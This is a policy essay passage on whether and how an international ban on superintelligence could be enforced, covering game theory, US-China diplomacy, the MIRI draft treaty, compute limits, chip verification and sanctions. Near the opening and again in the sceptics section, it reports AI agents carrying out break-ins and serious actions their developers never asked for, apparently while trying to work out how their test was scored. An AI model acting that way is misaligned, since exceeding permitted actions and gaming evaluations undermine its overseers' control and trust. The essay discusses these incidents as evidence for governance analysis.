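Companies reacted more than governments did. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, which it announced in August. On 12 September Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do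 the same. Evaluators may find problems, but only the other two proposals would slow AI development, and no company can carry those out alone.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", described the document as a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves. Politicians as far apart as Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had called for federal action, but by late September little federal action had followed.

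Earlier shocks usually led governments to restrict the thing that had frightened them. This one was a computer security failure that ended without a catastrophe, and few governments would give up a major technology over that. But it showed that AI agents can take serious actions their developers never asked for. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how their test was scored, a far more limited aim than taking over the world.

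### Carlsmith's example

Even governments that take the danger seriously might build superintelligence to stop a rival from getting it first. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks people are too quick to assume that this is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by building it no matter what the other side does.

In his example, a country believes that the risk of extinction is 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. Let extinction be worth 0, and let a future that the two countries shape together be worth 1. If the rival holds back, holding back too is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Building alone is worth 0.5*V*, where *V* is the value of a future that the country dominates. It gains by building only if

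*V* > 0.9/0.5 = 1.8.

A government that values winning alone at less than 1.8 times the shared future therefore has no reason to cheat if its rival shows restraint, even without inspections or penalties.

The table uses some invented numbers. In the first column of values, a future that the country dominates is worth 1.5 and one that its rival dominates is worth 0.5. In the second, they are worth 2 and 0. If both build, they are equally likely to finish first. The last column is for a government that values victory and defeat as in the first column but thinks there is no risk of extinction. It also expects the delay caused by restraint to reduce the benefits by a tenth.

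| Outcome | Moderate rivalry | Extreme rivalry | Denies the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Only this country builds | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Both build | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Only the rival builds | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Moderate rivalry makes this a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back if the other does. The country should still hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 65 per cent chance that its rival will too. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, since a country that announces that its rival is bound to race gives the rival a reason to do so. If a race made both sides so careless that the risk rose above 80 per cent, holding back would be better even if the rival was building.

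Extreme rivalry turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. In these examples, the shared future is worth exactly halfway between victory and defeat, so *V* can exceed 1.8 only if defeat is worth less than 0.2. A government would have to think that living in a world dominated by its rival was closer to extinction than to sharing power. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may well think so.

The result is also sensitive to the estimates of danger. If building first carried a 5 per cent risk and mutual restraint a 1 per cent risk, the threshold would fall from 1.8 to about 1.04, and even a slight preference for winning would lead a country to build. The researchers who gave a median of 5 per cent were not asked about a race, so the comparison is loose. But a government could accept their median estimate and still want to build first.

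### The cost of waiting

Restraint also delays whatever good superintelligence could do. About 0.75 per cent of people die each year, and Carlsmith supposes a further 0.1 per cent annual risk of some other catastrophe that ends civilisation or permanently cripples it. If safe superintelligence would remove both dangers, he estimates that someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term survival should accept another year's delay if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares mostly about people alive now, the minimum is 1 percentage point.

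He thinks safety research could easily achieve this for a few years, though perhaps not for decades. So his argument supports a long pause better than a permanent ban. If safety research had stopped making much progress, his argument would also count against waiting for near-certainty, which the October 2025 statement might require.

### Money and substitutes

AI companies would lose much more from a ban than DuPont lost from the one on CFCs. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, much of it on data centres. Investors who expect those data centres to run ever more capable systems would resist a limit on capability.

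Carlsmith describes a possible substitute, the "tool AI" proposed by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would avoid combining high capability, generality and autonomy in one system. Such tools might deliver many of the medical and commercial benefits, and companies could keep selling them under a ban. Carlsmith suspects the sacrifice would be larger than Aguirre hopes. If the most profitable product is an agent that can replace a skilled employee, a narrower tool won't satisfy the people who paid for the data centres.

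The heads of leading AI companies may still support a slowdown that applies to everyone, since it would hurt their companies less than pausing alone. It might even protect them from newer competitors. This is a reason to check what a proposed rule would require of Anthropic itself, though it does not make Amodei insincere.

### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments both say they want humans to stay in control of AI, and each wants an advantage over the other. At their September 2026 summit in Washington, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Their announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the Chinese one calls the subject AI and the American one calls it "super intelligence", or SI. Trump's officials use that term for AI in general, so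 their statements about SI often cover much more than AI that surpasses humans.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

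Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should go ahead without human involvement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi had urged Trump to work with him to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, but adds that by Trump's account the two men did not go into a definition of superintelligence. They could not have agreed to forbid superintelligence without defining it.

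On the same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. He conceded that the technology had "some bad elements". Xi has been more open to international rules. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that in July Xi called for open-source AI and help for developing countries, and said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country".

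Each position suits the country that holds it. The United States believes it is ahead and fears that rules would make it lose that lead, while China would gain from shared technology and from limits on the leader. The Soviet Union and the United States had a similar quarrel over the Baruch Plan. The new chip limits may slow China, but they also make it harder for Washington to persuade Beijing that a joint halt would not be a way to lock in American dominance.

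### Governments that deny the danger

Carlsmith points out that someone who doesn't believe in the risk is in neither a stag hunt nor a prisoner's dilemma. In the last column of the table, the government does better by building whether or not its rival builds, so it is not in a stag hunt. It is not in a prisoner's dilemma either, because it prefers both sides building (1.00) to both holding back (0.90). Both sides in a prisoner's dilemma would welcome an agreement that bound them equally, but this government would refuse one even if inspectors could guarantee perfect compliance.

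Its rival, which has the payoffs in the first column, then gets 0.48 by joining the race and 0.20 by staying out, so it will build as well, although it thinks the race is a terrible mistake. One powerful government's disbelief can therefore be enough to start a race. To prevent the race, others would have to change that government's mind, compensate it or coerce it.

The sceptics may be right, however, and their arguments are serious. One is that today's methods will not produce superintelligence. LeCun, who has spent decades building AI systems, told the French magazine Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Another is that great ability does not imply a desire for power, so a system that outperforms every scientist might still have only the narrow aims its developers gave it. Sceptics can also argue that failures will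 arrive gradually, giving people time to correct them. A ban also has drawbacks that do not depend on speculation, such as slower medical research and greater power for whoever decides which AI projects may go ahead.

Rapid progress since 2023 has made the first argument riskier to rely on. The break-ins are evidence against the idea that AI agents will reliably stay within the limits their developers set, though they are also consistent with the agents having narrow aims. A believer and a sceptic can both keep most of their original opinion after such incidents, as the two observers did after the same inspection alarm. More incidents might narrow their disagreement. But the sceptics' claim that failures will be correctable is hard to test safely, because the first clear evidence against it could be a failure that nobody can correct.

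The sceptics have a strong case against anyone who claims to know that superintelligence would kill everyone, but a weaker one against preparing a way to stop AI development, which Carlsmith calls "building the brakes". Someone who puts the risk at 2 per cent might reasonably oppose a ban today and still want governments to be able to impose one if the evidence pointed to a higher risk.

### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

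Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that AI and nuclear weapons are more different than alike. One difference is that private companies lead AI development, whereas states built the bomb. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models produced by companies in 2023 and two produced by governments. Governments can control domestic companies more easily than foreign states, so private leadership hinders restriction less than it might seem to. Klyman and Piliero also say that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the computing power needed for advanced models, so these two governments could restrict a large share of the work.

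They also argue that nuclear technology has a hard line between peaceful and military use and AI has none. They overstate how clear the line is for nuclear technology, since the same centrifuges can serve both purposes. AI's much wider range of uses is the more important difference. Someone who inspects a large data centre might learn a great deal about a country's economy and its army. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, that puts AI in the group of technologies least suited to arms control.

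Critics' best objection to the nuclear comparison is that AI models are easy to copy. Moving centrifuges and reactors across a border is slow and easy to notice, but once a company releases a model openly, anyone can download it and cheaply remove its safeguards. Inspectors who reach a bomb programme late can still seal the uranium. A ban on AI development would have to work before the model existed, because inspectors who arrived afterwards couldn't know how many copies had already left the building.

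Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues that a difference between nuclear weapons and superintelligence favours a ban. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot copy itself or resist being switched off, while a superintelligence might do both. He argues that no state has an interest in anyone building something that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition.

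If every government shared Browne's view of the danger, he would be right that AI is the easier case. Cheating on his ban would get a state something that might destroy it along with everyone else, rather than a weapon it can use to protect itself, as cheating on the NPT does. But a government that expects to keep control of AI sees the greatest military and economic advantage in history, and Klyman and Piliero note that AI's advantages don't level off as those of a nuclear arsenal do. Governments disagree about control, and whether the ban is easier or harder than the nuclear one depends on what they believe about it.

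Klyman and Piliero would rather limit how states use AI than who can build it. They cite a US–Soviet agreement on avoiding dangerous incidents at sea, which restrained how warships behaved without reducing their number. The incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions also limit use. Such measures are easier to agree on because neither country has to give up a model or a chip, but that also means they would not stop a company from training a superintelligence.

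## What enforcing a ban on superintelligence would require

A treaty that stopped companies from training a superintelligence would have to define the forbidden work, let rivals inspect one another's computers and settle what happens to violators. In November 2025, the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, published a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote it for a future in which leaders fear superintelligence much more than they do now. They modelled many of its fifteen articles on nuclear and chemical treaties, so readers can check where the comparison holds.

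### A coalition led by two rivals

The United States and China would lead the coalition and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body would do the daily work, much as the IAEA's staff do. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint pause that nobody enforced in other countries might last a couple of years.

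The nuclear counterpart is the collusion between the United States and the Soviet Union in the 1960s. The two superpowers policed other countries while keeping their own bombs, but to enforce a ban on superintelligence, the United States and China would mostly have to police each other.

The voting rules make that harder. The Council must approve every challenge inspection, which is a search of a suspected site on 24 hours' notice, and it acts only by consensus. China or the United States could therefore block a search on its own territory. The IAEA's Board votes by majority, so it was able to report Iran in September 2026 over Russian and Chinese objections.

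The MIRI draft's answer to the veto problem is close to Henry Wallace's view in 1946 that the other powers could act despite a veto. Under the draft, the United States and China each run their own verification effort, with access to everything the technical body learns.

### A limit that wears out

The draft forbids training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. Many models trained above the 10²⁴ limit are already free to download, so the draft also forbids using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. The main limit is deliberately low. It would prohibit repeating the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations.

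Nuclear rules use numbers too. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the IAEA counts plutonium in units of eight kilograms. Those numbers remain meaningful because a bomb-maker can do no more with eight kilograms of plutonium this year than last. But a fixed limit on training operations allows more capable AI models as researchers find better ways to train them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

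The table applies that rate to an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today. The last column is for 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips from the American company Nvidia.

| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 2 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 8 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

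After a little over four years, a training run too small to need permission could produce an ability that now takes a run at the forbidden limit. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed for training by a factor of about seven.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given test score with less computation than before. This would keep the limit meaningful, but each cut would subject more people's computers to it. The MIRI draft also allows quick changes to the limit, but it relies mainly on slowing the research. If restrictions on research reduced the yearly improvement from a factor of 3 to 1.3, the four years would become more than seventeen.

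Limits on training also do not cover what people do with finished models. Scher and colleagues admit that an AI able to do AI research would have to be monitored whenever it ran, which is much harder than monitoring training. They thought the models of August 2025 were not obviously able to do such research, but that judgement is now more than a year old.

### Finding the chips

The draft treats AI chips as the counterpart of enriched uranium. Chip production is a good chokepoint because it depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a monitored site, and countries outside the agreement would normally get none. Member countries could keep their chips under supervision,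 much as the NPT lets states keep reactors under safeguards.

The chips already sold are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The draft would allow clusters of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent in other chips, only at declared and monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

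| H100s in a cluster | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Planned registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

The last column comes from an appendix to the draft. The treaty text gives governments only 120 days to find and register every covered cluster, so its drafters apparently expect governments to miss the deadline for the smallest clusters.

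Large sites are hard to hide. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, and satellites can detect the power lines that a big data centre needs. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Chips leave no equivalent of uranium dust for inspectors to collect years later. But they typically stay in service for only a few years, so a hidden stock would lose its value if governments controlled the chip factories.

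Even a declared site could become dangerous if its government threw the inspectors out. With 100,000 H100 chips, a training run there would pass the ban's limit in three hours. That would not produce a superintelligence, and a run a thousand times larger would take almost four months, but other governments would still have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that scrapping the chips and their supply chain might extend the warning time to a decade or more. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI.

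### Forbidding research

The draft restricts research on better AI chips and research that would make general-purpose AI more capable, cheaper to train or possible to train outside monitored sites. It also bans funding, teaching and publishing work that the technical body classes as prohibited. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other narrow uses would remain legal.

The precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made nuclear weapons data secret by default. The Act only had to stop discoveries from spreading while government scientists continued to make them, but the draft has to stop anyone from making them at all. A leak would also do more damage, because someone who learns a better training method needs fewer chips, which makes chips a weaker chokepoint. Someone who learned how a hydrogen bomb works still needed plutonium or enriched uranium.

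Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of many of them. American and Chinese officials would interview them, monitor where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Some could get other jobs, as Soviet weapons scientists did through an international centre that opened in 1994. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers might escape notice.

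Whistleblowers may be the best way to find such a group. The draft offers them asylum, and people who fear superintelligence have an unusually strong reason to report a project trying to build it.

### Which checks are ready

Governments could begin some inspections immediately, but most of the technical verification methods do not exist in a usable form. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reviews the options, assuming that a well-resourced state would try to cheat.

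| Check | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Declared chips stay in place | Could start at once |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | The chips can run a model but not train a large one | Needs minor changes to existing technology |
| A secure processor added to each chip | What the chip is computing | Under two years to design and test one version |
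| Chips that report their own location | Nobody has moved them | Probably needs better protection against tampering |
| Repeating part of the declared work | The owner's records are honest | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |

The second method works because chips that train a model together have to exchange much more data than chips that produce text with a finished model. Inspectors would need to visit the site but wouldn't have to read anyone's code. Better training methods could weaken this check too, if they let distant chips work together while exchanging less data.

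Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough for remote monitoring would take two to five years to develop, and knew of no significant progress as of late 2025. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that some mechanisms that require hardware changes are not ready. Until they are, a ban would depend on foreign inspectors spending long periods inside data centres that companies and armed forces may both use, where the trade-off between transparency and security is worst.

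*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that better technology might not solve this. Software that makes it easier to detect a forbidden training run also makes it easier to infer a rival's military plans from its electricity use and chip records. The rival therefore shares less data, which increases suspicion and leads to demands for more access. Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a state is complying, but says nobody has shown that they would work against a hostile government.

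Governments would also have to make a political decision about how much uncertainty over compliance they can accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. As Daley says, neither number came from technical experts. The two sides gave up on banning underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. A ban on superintelligence could not so easily leave out the activities that are hardest to verify, because a single hidden project might be enough to defeat it.

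### Sanctions, then air strikes

The draft's first measures against violators are diplomacy, restrictions on trade and assets, and visa bans. If these fail or there is no time for them, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it, seize its chips or bomb the site. That member would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was gone. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

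The NPT does not authorize attacks on nuclear sites, but Israel and the United States have attacked them in Iraq, Syria and Iran. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The strike is a precedent for the decision to attack, but a poor one for what an attack can achieve, since most of Iran's highly enriched uranium seems to have survived.

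In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky calls for air strikes on illegal data centres, even in North Korea, which he says may have about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea built an illegal data centre with stolen chips and ignored a warning, he would strike it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but would accept the risk because he thinks everyone will die otherwise.

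The case for a strike holds if superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent has to weigh it against the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and might reasonably decide not to attack. The target may not believe in the danger, and would then see the strike as unprovoked. The draft treaty's promise not to retaliate would not bind a country that never signed. In 1964 the United States decided against bombing China's nuclear sites, even though China could not yet have retaliated with a nuclear weapon.

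The attacker might also choose the wrong building. Aluminium smelters use about as much power as large data centres, and Scher and colleagues suggest inspecting smelters for hidden chips. Suppose 1,000 sites worldwide look suspicious from space and one hides an illegal project. If analysts wrongly accuse 1 per cent of the innocent sites, they will accuse about ten of them along with the guilty one. Inspections could correct these mistakes, but the countries most likely to be targets are the least likely to admit inspectors.

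A strike can also come too late. Daley warns that if monitors detect a forbidden training run only after the model has been trained and copied, the information no longer serves as a warning. Bombing the data centre would then destroy the chips but not the copies stored elsewhere.

The legal case for a strike is also weak. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is far from an imminent attack, even if the model might later be deadly. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid in 1981, though Israel had also called it self-defence. The Council could authorise a strike on a data centre, but Russia, Britain and France could each veto it, as could the two leaders of the coalition.

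### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain one another without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and go as far as bombing data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in this position.

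The appeal of this approach is that governments don't have to agree about the risk of extinction. Even if the Chinese government dismissed that risk, it could still want to stop an American company from building a decisive weapon, and the American government could likewise want to stop a Chinese company.

The proposal's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence punishes the use of a weapon, while this proposal would punish the development of superintelligence. A missile launch is hard to miss, but nobody knows what the last step before superintelligence would look like. A rival would have to guess when to act, risking defeat if it waited too long and a war over an ordinary commercial product if it acted too early. Repeated sabotage would also give developers a reason to hide or disperse their chips, as attacks and threats gave Iraq and Iran a reason to hide their nuclear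 work.

Threatening sabotage also has the assurance problem that weakens many sanctions. A company that stopped short of superintelligence would still be a powerful competitor, and a rival might sabotage it anyway. The MIRI draft at least sets out which projects are legal and gives their owners a way to show that they comply. Threats of sabotage may be more useful for enforcing such limits than for replacing them.

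### How a ban would end

The MIRI draft has no end date. It suggests lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). It also mentions controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored AI project. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its covered chips and chip-making equipment. An NPT member can leave after three months and keep its enrichment plants. The draft's withdrawal rule is sensible, but it may be hard to enforce against a government that has already decided to leave.

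In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how arms and environmental treaties end, and found none that set particular conditions for ending the whole treaty. He then compared possible conditions for ending an AI agreement. A fixed date is easy to verify but is unrelated to the danger. A panel of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its judgement. A period without AI accidents would be weak evidence that faster development was safe, and someone who wanted to keep the ban could cause an accident on purpose.

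Finke recommends a five-year term for the agreement. A new organisation would use that time to propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on any, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A member could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up.

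The two plans differ most in what happens if the great powers disagree. Under Finke's plan the limits would lapse, as New START's did, so a government that wanted to race would only have to refuse every proposal for five years. Under the MIRI draft the limits would stay, so either the United States or China could keep them long after the danger had passed, perhaps because it expected to lose the race that would follow. Finke is probably right that governments will more readily join an agreement they can leave.

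The NPT offers a compromise. Its initial term was 25 years, after which a majority of its members could decide how long to extend it but could not vote to end it.

### The fear of concentrated power

Enforcement on this scale would give governments extensive control over computing. Officials would know where every large group of AI chips was, approve medium-sized training runs and question researchers about their work. Power would also be very unequal between countries. The United States and China could amend the agreement by themselves, whereas an NPT amendment needs a majority of members, and they could approve exceptions for training runs above the limit.

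*Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that governments already ban dangerous technologies and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. It adds that the proposed ban would also bar governments from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse their plan, but think doing nothing is riskier. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps ten people or fewer would control the world's most powerful technology.

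The reply about nuclear treaties is partly right. IAEA inspectors have worked in democracies for decades without making them less free, but they visit a small number of specialised plants, and most people never handle enriched uranium. Nuclear secrecy did restrict free speech, as the *Progressive* case showed, although it affected few people. AI research is much more widespread, and a government could use the list of researchers or the right to inspect data centres against its critics. The argument about a company's power also assumes that someone will soon be able to build and control a superintelligence. A person who doubts this would see the new government powers as a risk with little benefit.

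How intrusive enforcement became would depend largely on whether the limits on research worked. The book's website says that if governments act soon, a ban need not intrude on ordinary people more than nuclear controls do. It accepts that if progress continues, a laptop might be enough for serious AI development in ten years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try. If algorithms kept improving despite the ban, governments would have to choose between monitoring those computers and letting the ban fail.
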